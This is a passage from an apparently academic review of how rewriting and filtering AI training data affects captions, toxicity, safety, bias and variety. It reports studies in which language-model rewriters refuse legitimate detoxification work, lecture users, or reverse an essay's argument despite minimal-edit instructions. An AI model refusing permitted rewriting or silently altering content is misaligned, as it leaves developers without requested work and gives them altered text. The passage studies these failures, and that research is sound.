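| Original web captions | 75.1 | 81.0 | 85.5 | 48.7% | 34.1% |
| Generated from the image alone | 102.5 | 100.9 | 96.9 | 43.2% | 12.9% |
| Rewritten from the old caption alone | 71.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Equal mix of web and generated | 90.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | – | – |
| CapsFusion | 107.7 | 112.4 | 115.7 | 49.8% | 20.0% |

Rewriting captions from their text alone gave worse results than leaving the web captions unchanged. Captions generated from the image helped a great deal at first, but on most of the captioning tests the benefit peaked at around 30 million pairs and then declined. A developer who looked only at the results for 10 million pairs would have missed this. The COCO score doesn't reflect the loss of names, because COCO captions are also short and generic. In the published examples, models trained on web or merged captions could identify celebrities, artworks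 and book authors, while the model trained on generated captions could not. Training on merged captions still left the ability to read text in images well below the level reached with web captions.

The model that merges captions in CapsFusion doesn't receive the image either. If a web caption names the wrong person, the merged caption may attach that name to whoever is in the picture. A fourth approach avoids this by giving one model both the image and the old text. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe each image and then consult the image's title. GPT-4o could add the name of a person or place only if the image supported it. This rule keeps out false names, but it can also exclude true ones, such as the name of a festival when the photograph shows only a singer on an unmarked stage.

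### Lost variety and the limits of scale

Generated captions are also less varied than web captions. In the CapsFusion data, captions generated from the image alone had less than a fifth as many distinct three-word sequences as the web captions. Nguyen and colleagues had already suggested that this lack of variety limits the benefit of recaptioning large datasets. They trained CLIP models on pools of 12.8 million to 1.28 billion image-caption pairs, keeping the web captions that best matched their images and using generated captions for other images. On ImageNet, an object-recognition test, this beat the best method using only web captions by 2.5 points with a pool of 400 million pairs, but by only 1.2 points with 1.28 billion.

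Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that the gap in diversity or the growing importance of image quality may be the cause, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. The effect also depends on the task, because generated captions kept improving retrieval at every scale.

A more direct test used the captioning model BLIP2. When its developers tuned it on COCO captions, its score on a captioning benchmark rose from 80.6 to 119.7, but its captions used 28% fewer distinct three-word sequences. CLIP models trained on the tuned model's captions were slightly better at retrieval but classified only 22.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 28.1% for those trained on the untuned model's captions. The captioning models date from 2023 and wrote short captions, so the figures may not hold for newer ones, but they show that a captioner with a better benchmark score can produce worse training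 data.

### Richer captions, more errors

Newer captioning models write much longer descriptions, which leaves more room for error. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues compared human COCO captions with three kinds of enriched caption for the same images in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024). They fine-tuned a captioning model, BLIP, on each set and examined its captions for new images. In the table, the first figure in each pair describes the training captions and the second the output of the model trained on them. The stereotyping score measures how much more easily a classifier can guess a person's gender from the captions than from human-written ones.

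| Training captions | Share of objects mentioned | Wrong gender | Stereotyping score | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (COCO) | 42.6% → 45.7% | 0% → 3.1% | 0 → 5.5 | 0% → 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 44.6% → 48.0% | 1.4% → 4.2% | 1.2 → 6.3 | 3.5% → 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 59.4% → 56.9% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.2% → 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 61.7% → 56.3% | 2.5% → 3.4% | 17.4 → 14.3 | 20.7% → 21.5% |

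Sets of captions that mentioned more objects were more stereotyped and mentioned more objects that weren't in the pictures. ShareGPT4V captions, which were written by GPT-4 with vision and averaged 166 tokens, also described men and women differently. They were more likely to mention a handbag when the picture showed a man than when it showed a woman, while human captions mentioned handbags almost equally often for both. Models trained on the captions mostly kept these tendencies.

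Hirota and colleagues conclude that training amplifies both problems, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that models inherit them from their training captions. The human captions score zero because they are the reference, yet the model trained on them invented an object in 4.7% of its captions, so some of the added error must come from BLIP. The model trained on ShareGPT4V was also slightly less stereotyped than its training data. The correlation between detail and stereotyping is almost perfect (R² = 0.99), but it is based on only four sets of captions.

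Zhang and colleagues found that captions can be more detailed without containing more invented details when they trained a captioning model specifically to avoid inventing them. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 43,408 captions that people had checked. The tuned model then wrote eight captions per image, and a larger critic model selected the best and worst. Further training made the model more likely to write captions like the best ones and less likely to write captions like the worst. They matched the average length of the two groups so that the model wouldn't just learn to write less. When progress stalled, they repeated the process with fresh captions from the improved model.

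On a held-out test set, the share of captions with no invented detail rose from 48.3% to 77.9%. The improvement was larger on images from Recap-DataComp-1B, an earlier recaptioned dataset, where the share rose from 29.7% to 73.3% with nearly the same number of details per caption. GPT-4o judged the results but had also written the first draft of the training captions, so an independent judge would be more convincing. At 77.9%, a dataset of 100 million captions still contains about 22 million with at least one invented detail.

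Vision-language models trained on these datasets showed the same difference. Only 33.8% of the captions written by a model trained on 20 million pairs from Recap-DataComp-1B were free of invented details, compared with 73.9% for a model trained on the corrected captions and 68.4% for one trained on web captions. The Recap-DataComp-1B pairs used different images, which may account for some of the gap. Training on the corrected captions instead of web captions also raised average accuracy at identifying things in 20 categories from 36.3% to 43.8%. But accuracy fell from 41.3% to 34.0% on medical images and from 50.3% to 45.6% on military ones, so some specialist knowledge may still be easier to learn from the original text.

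For text-to-image models, wrong details do more damage than missing ones. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, fine-tuned a model on 8,012 images while varying how many caption sentences contained errors and how many regions of the image the captions described. Correct captions with no extra regions gave an average score of 0.320 on a test of following prompts, while captions with three extra regions but errors throughout gave 0.300. The test measured only whether the model drew what the prompt asked for, not whether it also drew things nobody had requested, so the result doesn't show that it's safe to leave things out of a caption.

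### Captions that leave out unsafe content

That question matters when developers instruct a captioning model to omit unsafe content. *VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) does this to remove a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, from a trained image generator. The generator first makes images that contain the unwanted concept. A vision-language model then describes each image, leaving out any nudity, suggestive content or exposed body parts, and checks its caption for any that remains. The generator makes a second image from each cleaned caption. Further training makes the generator more likely to produce images like the second than like the first.

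Han and colleagues built 800 such pairs for each concept they treated this way. On 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 269 exposed body parts before training and 46 after, a reduction of 82.9%. An earlier method did almost as well, with 47, but left more exposed female breasts. The cleaned captions also helped preserve harmless content. When Han and colleagues replaced the second images with ones generated from an empty prompt, the model became worse at drawing in the styles it was supposed to keep.

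VCE never labels an unsafe image with its cleaned caption. A developer who recaptions a web dataset could easily do this by cleaning the text and keeping the picture. Neither VCE nor the other image studies described here tested the effects, so they have to be inferred from how the models learn.

Suppose a text-to-image dataset has 950 pictures captioned "a woman on a beach" and 50 captioned "a nude woman on a beach". If the rewriter deletes "nude", all 1,000 pictures share one caption. A model that fitted the rewritten data perfectly would draw a nude woman in response to 5% of requests for "a woman on a beach", whereas one that fitted the original data perfectly would never do so. More generally, if a cleaned caption belongs to s safe pictures and u unsafe ones, the model should produce unsafe content for u / (s + u) of requests with that caption. The model would also associate the word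 "nude" less strongly with nudity, so explicit requests might work less well, but users who made ordinary requests would see more unsafe content.

If the training captions for a vision-language model describe a photograph of a stabbing as "two men in a street", the model may learn to leave visible violence out of its own descriptions. That would make it less useful for screening images, including those in the next training set.

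Evidence from cropping supports the idea that mismatched captions affect a model, though these captions mention things absent from the picture rather than omit things present in it. Developers often crop pictures to a square, and a caption written beforehand may mention objects that are no longer there. *i1* (2026), an open text-to-image model, got better results when trained on captions made after cropping than on captions made before. Extra objects in captions are easy to notice because the model fails to draw them on request, whereas a missing mention of nudity or violence would be noticed only if a generated picture happened to contain it.

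### How much filtering the images achieves

A developer can avoid the mismatch by deleting the unsafe picture along with its caption. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image model on about 8 million images, varying only the share that the safety classifier LlavaGuard had marked as unsafe. To reach the higher shares, they duplicated unsafe images. They generated 10,000 pictures with each trained model, using 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

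| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

The overall rates are high because nine in ten prompts were adversarial. The exact rates varied across three other classifiers, but under each one the model trained on no unsafe images still produced the least unsafe output. When training length was fixed, the proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in the full dataset and 26.2% in a dataset of one million. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

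For safe prompts, the unsafe share of the training data made no difference. Friedrich and colleagues changed which images the model saw without cleaning the captions, which may explain the apparent conflict with the beach example. If the captions of unsafe pictures mostly described the unsafe content, the model could learn to associate that content with particular words, and cleaning the captions would weaken the association. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, but repeating it with cleaned captions would test it directly.

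Even with every flagged image removed, the model produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of prompts. Friedrich and colleagues tried to explain this remaining rate by applying a stricter filter, which kept an image only if all four classifiers labeled it safe. The filter discarded another 14.7% of the images, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the model can combine harmless concepts it has learned into a harmful picture. A text encoder (the part that interprets the prompt) trained for safety lowered the remaining rate to 9.6%, so some of the risk depends on how the model represents words.

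The main datasets contained images generated by other models. When Friedrich and colleagues trained on 1.49 million real web images instead, again with every flagged image removed, unsafe output rose to 23.1%. The dataset's smaller size is unlikely to be the reason, since a filtered set of only 769,000 synthetic images gave 15.3%. The real images probably also differed in subject, style and captions, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. But it suggests that results from synthetic images may make filtering look more effective than it would be on web data.

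The benefit of filtering also shrank after further training. Fine-tuning on a small set of attractive real images, all of which the four classifiers labeled safe, raised unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3% in the model trained without unsafe images. Unsafe output also rose by 4.4 to 6.0 percentage points in the models trained on unsafe images, which remained less safe overall.

Filtering worked best for content that a model can draw only if it has seen examples in training. Models produced clearly more nudity and sexual content as the unsafe share of their training data rose, but hate and self-harm showed no consistent relationship with that share. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original dataset but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that those images added to unsafe output. Removing the most common kind of unsafe image therefore does not necessarily reduce unsafe output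 the most.

### How filtering changed who appears in the data

Deleting images can also change which people appear in a model's training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes an early case, in which the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data generated more images of men than of women, while one trained on the filtered data generated almost only images of men. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

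OpenAI suggested two likely reasons. The dataset may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, and the classifier may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later mentioned the same two causes. The filter was also deliberately strict. It removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI trained another classifier to tell whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, that image counted four times as much in training (0.8 / 0.2). This made up for similar images that the filter had removed, and the frequencies of "man" and "woman" returned to within 1% of their original values.

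Recaptioning would keep the images of women that a filter would delete, but the new captions could describe the women differently. A rewriter that treats ordinary descriptions of women's bodies or clothes as suggestive would remove more detail from their captions than from men's. OpenAI's per-image weights couldn't restore that detail, because they only change how much each image counts in training.

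## What single rewrites lose, add or refuse, and whose text is affected

A rewriter can make the same mistakes with a text as with a caption, and others besides, because a text usually has an author who is trying to make a point. In the invented forum post, the author calls Councillor Marsh an idiot for voting against a tram line in March and gives up on her. A rewrite that leaves out the month loses a fact. A rewrite in which Marsh objects to the cost invents one, because the post gives no reason for her vote. If the author now only has doubts about Marsh, the rewrite has changed the stance. Turning the post into a short guide to how councils vote on transport changes the genre, and such a guide has no natural place for the month or for one resident's anger. The rewriter may also refuse the task and return an apology.

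### The Duluth postcard

Maini and colleagues illustrate recontextualization with a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page has a few sentences of history and then website clutter, such as an invitation to register and comment. The rewriter turned it into a conversation between a parent and a child who has seen the picture. The paper prints only the opening of the conversation, so later lines may include some of the details that the table lists as missing.

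| Source page | Opening of the rewrite |
|---|---|
| The picture is a postcard | Kept |
| It shows a lynching | Kept |
| Duluth, Minnesota | Missing (only "our country") |
| 1920 | "A long time ago" |
| Three victims | "Some people" |
| The victims were Black | Missing |
| Two bodies are still hanging and the third is on the ground | People "hanging from trees" |
| Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the U.S. | Missing |

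The rewrite also improves the page by removing the clutter. Losing the sentence about souvenirs does more harm than losing the date, because a student model could learn the date from many other pages about Duluth. Readers learn from that sentence why the postcard exists and that many Americans bought and kept such pictures. Without it, lynching looks like the act of a few hateful people, and the word "postcard" is puzzling.

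The rewrite also adds trees, which the source doesn't mention. The rewriter may have added them because so many descriptions of lynchings include them. Comparing the two texts can show only that the source doesn't support this detail. Checking whether it is also false would require a historical account of the Duluth killings.

Some of the other additions were intended. The prompt required an explanation of why the subject is sensitive, and the parent explains that lynchings often had to do with racism and a lack of respect for people "who are different from us". But this wording places the parent and child outside the group the mob attacked, a point of view the original page doesn't have. A reader can infer that race was involved, but not that the victims were Black.

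Most of the losses come from the genre of the rewrite. A parent comforting a small child would be unlikely to mention Duluth or 1920, while a textbook chapter could include both. The format is chosen at random, so which facts survive depends partly on chance. One example can't show how often this happens, but Maini and colleagues chose it to demonstrate that their method works, so it is unlikely to be among their worst rewrites.

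### Changed claims in detoxifying paraphrases

A detoxifying paraphrase keeps the genre of its source, so it should lose less. The rewritten 4chan messages that Jiang and colleagues publish keep much of the content, but several change who believes what. In one, a user accuses another of wanting foreigners to swarm the country and destroy its national identity. The rewrite describes the accused person as "concerned about immigration and its potential impact on national identity", which is the accuser's own worry. The next sentence of the original insults the voters of two parties, and the rewrite presents this insult as the accused person's belief about those voters. The prompt included an instruction not to add opinions, but none to keep track of whose opinions they were.

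A rewrite can also keep a claim but change how believable it sounds. In a message full of abuse, another user wrote that England "has 49% leftists" and that none of them voted for Brexit. In the cleaned version, 49% is the share of English voters who "identify as left-leaning", and the claim about Brexit is still there. The ranting tone of the original gives readers good reason to distrust the figures, but in the rewrite they look like survey results. A metric that counts surviving facts would give this rewrite a good score, although a student model trained on it may learn an exaggeration as a statistic.

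The model wrote questions and answers about the facts in each exchange, and these sometimes left out a condition. For example, one user predicted that a new tax would drive multinational mining companies to move their operations to Africa. The model turned this into a question about where such companies operate, with the answer "Africa".

Some toxic sentences have no faithful polite version, because hostility is all they contain. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) had nine open models rewrite toxic sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian. One Russian author declares himself a man and calls his readers shit. In the rewrite he tells them that they are wrong, which replaces the insult with a claim he never made. People have the same difficulty. In a human-written pair that the researchers included in their prompts as an example, a demand to impale a woman's husband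 became a demand to punish him severely. Safety and closeness to the source conflict in such cases, and a developer might do better to delete the sentence than to train on a milder opinion that nobody expressed.

But models seem to stray further than people. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, repeated ParaDetox, an earlier project in which crowdworkers had rewritten toxic sentences, with GPT-4o mini in place of the workers. They then trained the same small model, BART-large, on each set of rewrites.

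| BART-large trained on | Rated non-toxic | Similarity to the source | Rated fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 96% | 0.85 | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini rewrites | 98% | 0.70 | 91% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the two sets are of comparable quality, which is fair if fluency and similarity matter equally, but the drop in similarity matters more for a training corpus that is supposed to preserve information. The score doesn't show whether the lost 0.15 consists of facts, opinions or wording. An even simpler method, deleting every word on a list of toxic terms, scored 0.96 for similarity on hate speech, but a classifier rated only 65% of the results as non-toxic.

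### Changed conclusions in edited essays

Models can change an argument even when the text is harmless and they are told to leave the content alone. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays for or against self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and revised them after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the first drafts and the experts' comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. In some prompts they asked for a general revision, in some for the essay to be finished or expanded, and in others for only minimal edits or grammar corrections.

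The models often changed an essay's conclusion, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. One student argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and that America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, wrote that the "drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's premise. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which the premise no longer supports, but deleted "perhaps" and added that this would hold until the country could introduce the cars efficiently. An embedding comparison would probably miss the reversal.

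In another essay, the student listed arguments on both sides before favouring self-driving cars. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, left out the objections that the technology would take time to learn and would cost other industries money. It also turned the student's conclusion that the benefits come "to the forefront" into a call for continued investment and deployment. All three models moved the essays in the same direction, here towards support for self-driving cars.

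The supposedly minimal edits removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, depending on the model, while the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any class of word by less than 5%. Many of the lost pronouns were in sentences about the writer's own experience, which matters if developers hope the corpus will preserve what people think and why.

Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of the changed conclusions but don't report a rate, so a developer can't use the essays to estimate how many documents in a thousand would be affected. The set-up may also have encouraged the changes. The experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so their comments conflicted with the instruction to correct only the grammar when a model received both. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models changed the essays' emotional tone even more without the comments.

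A separate experiment in the same paper studied people writing with a model, rather than a model editing finished text. A hundred people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Among those who had the model generate much of their text, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote alone. However, participants chose how heavily to use the model, and people without a strong opinion may have been more inclined to let it write the essay.

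Neither experiment involved safety rewriting or training a student model. But a safety rewriter has more freedom than a grammar checker, and its prompt often calls for neutral language. If a model can reverse an argument while correcting grammar, telling it to change the tone is unlikely to make it more careful with the content.

### Changes to harmless text

The privacy test by Jiang and colleagues gives the clearest figures on unnecessary changes. In it, Gemini Pro 1.5 replaced 99% of private strings (its recall) with a precision of 0.80. They built the test from more than 20,000 sentences containing made-up identifiers such as passport and driving licence numbers. For every identifier that consisted only of digits, they put the same digits into a second, harmless sentence, for example as the number of pen strokes in a drawing, so the model had to decide from the context whether to change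 the number.

Precision depends on how common private numbers are, so a developer can't carry the figure of 0.80 over to a real corpus. Let π be the proportion of numbers that are private, r the recall, and f the proportion of harmless numbers that the rewriter changes. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

About half the numbers in the test were private. With π = 0.5 and r = 0.99, a precision of 0.80 means that f is about 0.25, so the rewriter changed roughly a quarter of the harmless numbers. If only one number in a hundred were private, the same r and f would give a precision of about 0.04, and about 96 of every 100 changed numbers would be harmless. Precision on web text should be much higher than 0.04, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose harmless numbers that looked like identifiers. But for any given r and f, precision falls as targets become rarer, and the same formula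 applies to insults or threats in a corpus of mostly civil text.

The rewriter made these changes even though its prompt included two instructions to leave harmless sentences unchanged, with "COMPLETELY" in capitals. Improving the examples helped more than adding emphasis. When every example in the prompt contained private data, precision began to fall after two examples for Gemini Pro 1.5 and after eight for the smaller Flash 8B. Making half of the examples harmless reversed the decline. A developer writing a detoxification prompt could likewise include civil posts paired with identical outputs.

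The code experiment covered 479 repositories, and its prompt prohibited changing variable names. In one line, the model still replaced the variable that held a password with "abcdef", which isn't defined anywhere, so the program would fail to compile. Jiang and colleagues point out that software can detect many such errors automatically.

Other errors in their examples would be harder to find. One program originally read an identifier from the user's device, but the rewritten version contains a fixed, made-up identifier. The code is still valid, but every device would report the same value. Even a change that agreed with the human experts' labels could do damage. Both the experts and the model treated a "public key token" in a project file as private, although it identifies a published software library. With a made-up token, the file no longer refers to that library.

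### Refusals as a hidden filter

A rewriter may also refuse to process a document containing hate speech, even though its task is to clean the text up, because safety training teaches models to decline harmful requests. If the developer then drops the document, the pipeline has filtered it out instead of rewriting it.

The best-documented case is ParaDeHate, a dataset of hate speech and polite rewrites that Yuan and colleagues made with GPT-4o mini. They chose this model because it complied with 80% of requests in a 20-request trial, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. They started with 11,905 posts from four collections of hate speech. The model failed to rewrite 4,103 of them at first, and a second prompt with more detailed instructions recovered only 474. The finished dataset has 8,276 pairs and leaves out the other 3,629 posts (30.5%).

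Some of the 4,103 failures may not have been refusals. The pipeline also checks rewrites for toxicity and preserved meaning, but the number of finished pairs equals the number of posts that the model didn't fail on. Either the checks rejected nothing, or the failures include some posts that the model rewrote badly. To justify removing the failed posts, Yuan and colleagues suggest that they may have been meaningless or beyond repair, and note that the crowdworkers in the original ParaDetox project couldn't rewrite everything either. That may be true of many posts, but a different prompt recovered 474, so a refusal doesn't prove that a text is beyond repair.

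*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested which texts models refuse to detoxify. Nine models received the same one-sentence instruction to detoxify a text and preserve its meaning, applied to about 47,000 toxic texts from three English datasets. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and depended heavily on both the model and the dataset. Mixtral, for example, had the lowest rate on ParaDetox (3.7%) and the highest on HateXplain (32.5%), which has many words for social groups. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well refuse at different rates.

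These figures include partial refusals, in which a model rewrites the text but adds moral advice. A full refusal enters the corpus as an apology unless someone removes it. A partial refusal is more likely to go unnoticed, and a student model trained on the rewrite of a rude remark about a football manager may then learn to lecture people about respect.

For almost every model, the refused texts were more toxic on average than the datasets they came from. Swearing mattered less, since only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain texts contained a swear word. Neither text length nor grammatical complexity was a consistent factor. Refusals therefore remove many of the texts that the developer wanted a rewriter for.

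Models also refuse to rewrite texts on some subjects more often than others. Im and colleagues calculated a ratio R for each kind of group attacked or mentioned in the texts. R is the group's share of the refused texts divided by its share of all texts, so an R above 1 means that models refused texts involving that group more often than average.

| Subject of the text | R |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
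| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Class, culture, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity | 1.16 to 1.30 |
| Disability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

If a subject has a share s of the texts and the overall refusal rate is r, its share after the refused texts are gone is roughly

s′ = s(1 − Rr) / (1 − r)

If 10% of the texts concern religion and the rewriter refuses 20% overall, hostile texts about religion make up 8.8% of what remains, while a subject of the same size with the ratio for gender would grow to 10.5%. These modest shifts change what a student model could learn about prejudice, because evidence of hostility towards religious groups becomes scarcer than evidence of sexism. The ratios describe whom the texts are about, not who wrote them. Another model, Phi-4, assigned the subjects and identified the refusals, agreeing with one human annotator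 about refusals on 83.5% of a sample of 200 outputs.

The pattern varies by language. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese ones. Im and colleagues suspect the Chinese figure is low because models overlook harmful content in Chinese rather than rewrite it better. Political ideology had the highest ratio in French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. The texts came from different datasets, so some of the variation may not be due to language.

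Using several rewriters reduces the problem, since one model may accept what another refuses. Moskovskiy and colleagues did this and also trained a classifier to recognize refusals in the output. They ranked the rewrites by multiplying a politeness score by a score for similarity to the source. This ranking is unlikely to select a refusal, which scores low on similarity, or an unchanged insult, which scores low on politeness. They also discarded texts whose toxicity didn't fall far enough, reasoning that these couldn't be detoxified. Such a rule favours texts that are easy to clean. The finished dataset has 4,000 pairs per language, although the researchers started with 15,697 texts in Russian. They don't report a refusal rate.

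The loss may be acceptable to a developer, who might have deleted the worst texts anyway. But if a developer describes a corpus as rewritten without publishing how many documents dropped out, other people will assume it still covers everything in the original. Yuan and colleagues publish their counts, so readers can calculate the 30.5%.

### Whose text reaches the rewriter

Errors by the classifier or word list that selects documents for rewriting affect some groups more than others. Researchers established this several years ago for filtering and for detoxifying models. Im and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Albert Xu and colleagues, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, which found that detoxification worked less well on African American English and other minority dialects. In the same year, Johannes Welbl and colleagues reported in *Challenges in Detoxifying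 Language Models* that reducing toxicity made models worse at handling texts in the dialects of marginalized groups and texts about those groups. Part of the cause is that toxicity classifiers give high scores to too many harmless texts that are written in these dialects or contain words for minorities.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested how filters affect mentions of real people. They took five samples of English web pages, each with about 103,000 documents, and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people. The samples contained an average of 128,025 mentions. They grouped the people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the proportion of mentions that each safety filter removed.

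| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |

Women generally lost more mentions than men. With the FastText classifier, Western women lost mentions at three times the rate of Western men. But the absolute differences were small, all below one percentage point for the classifiers. Even the harshest word list would only reduce women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. Most of the imbalance was already in the web pages and in the database, which contains far more men than women.

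The filters also had a narrower effect that the average doesn't show. Men mentioned in the removed sentences had much the same occupations as men in the whole sample. Among Western women, the most common occupation in the removed sentences was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. A developer may want to remove much of this material, but the word lists also matched ordinary language. The five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "married to" and "of white", so the filter could flag a sentence about someone's marriage as hate speech.

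The choice of classifier also affects which text is rewritten. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. Two developers using the same rewriter with different classifiers would therefore rewrite largely different documents. Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones rarely describe their filters in enough detail to reproduce them. The report on the Dolma corpus was an exception, and it included a test of the toxicity classifier on different dialects of English.

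All these results concern deletion, and the benchmark counts the people mentioned in texts rather than the people who wrote them. None of the studies measures what happens when a rewriter receives the flagged texts. A simple calculation shows what to expect if the classifier has a higher false-positive rate for one dialect than another.

In a hypothetical corpus of a million harmless posts, 900,000 are in dialect A and 100,000 in dialect B. A classifier wrongly flags 4% of the posts in A and 16% of those in B. A rewriter then leaves half of the flagged posts in each dialect unchanged and rewrites the other half in dialect A.

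| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 36,000 (4%) | 16,000 (16%) |
| Altered by the rewriter | 18,000 (2%) | 8,000 (8%) |

A harmless post in dialect B is four times as likely to be altered as one in dialect A, even though the rewriter itself has no bias. Dialect B's share of the corpus falls from 10% to 9.2%. A reviewer who checked a random sample of altered posts could easily miss this, because more than two thirds of them would be in dialect A. The reviewer would see the difference only by comparing the share of posts altered in each dialect.

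If f is the false-positive rate for a dialect and c is the proportion of flagged harmless posts that the rewriter alters, then the rewriter alters f × c of the dialect's harmless posts. Deletion has the same effect as c = 1, since it removes every flagged post, so this rewriter does half as much damage to dialect B as deletion would. If a rewriter left all harmless text alone, c would be zero and the classifier's bias would no longer matter. In practice, c may differ between dialects, because a model can mistake a dialect's grammar for an error. If the rewriter altered 80% of the flagged harmless posts in dialect B instead of half, it would change 12.8% of all harmless posts in that dialect.

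## Uniform style and lost variety across a rewritten corpus

Rewriting a corpus can cause homogenization, in which documents become more alike in wording, style or opinion. A rewriter can remove most of the dialect and stylistic variety from a corpus without any single rewrite looking wrong. If it turns a million breathless posts into calm, tidy prose, a student model can't learn breathless writing from the rewrites.

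### How a corpus narrows

Take any feature of a text that software can count, such as average sentence length. Let X be a source drawn at random from the corpus, and Y the value of the feature in its rewrite. The law of total variance splits the spread of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

E[Y|X] is the average over many rewrites of the same source. Var(E[Y|X]), the between-source variance, measures how much these averages differ between sources. E[Var(Y|X)], the within-source variance, measures how much rewrites of a single source differ from each other. Text generated from one fixed prompt, without sources, has only the second kind of variance.

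A rewriter can shrink the stylistic variance between sources. For example, a rewriter whose usual sentence is 18 words long might move each post's average sentence length three quarters of the way to 18.

| Post | Topic, before and after | Words per sentence, source | Words per sentence, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tram line | 8 | 15.5 |
| B | Football | 12 | 16.5 |
| C | Gardening | 20 | 18.5 |
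| D | Taxes | 24 | 19.5 |
| Variance | | 40 | 2.5 |

If repeated rewrites of the same post have a variance of 1, the total variance in sentence length is 3.5, a drop of more than 90%. In general, a rewriter that closes a share c of the gap keeps (1 − c)² of the between-source variance, so closing half the gap removes three quarters of that variance.

The four topics differ as much as before, which can hide the loss of stylistic variety. If a measure combined topic and style, and topic contributed a variance of 400 on the same scale, the total would fall only from 440 to 403.5, or about 8%, even though the variance from style fell from 40 to 3.5.

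### Measures of variety

Researchers use several measures of variety, and a corpus can narrow without all of them registering it.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | Counts distinct words, adjusted for the length of the text | Whether every text uses the same rich vocabulary |
| N-gram concentration | Counts the distinct sequences of n words in a sample, or the share taken up by the most common ones | Texts with the same tone or structure but different words |
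| Mean pairwise similarity | Averages the overlap between all pairs of documents | Small clusters: if 115 of 1,000 documents share an opening, only 1.3% of pairs do |
| Embedding spread | Measures how far apart the documents' embeddings are | Most differences of form |
| G-Vendi | Estimates how many different things a model would learn from the documents | Possibly dialect and personal voice, since its tests covered only reasoning tasks |

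Embedding similarity is a poor guide to similarity of form. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of model answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Embedding similarity correlated with the meaning ratings at 0.42 but with the form ratings at only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance. The best predictor of the form ratings was whether the answers used lists.

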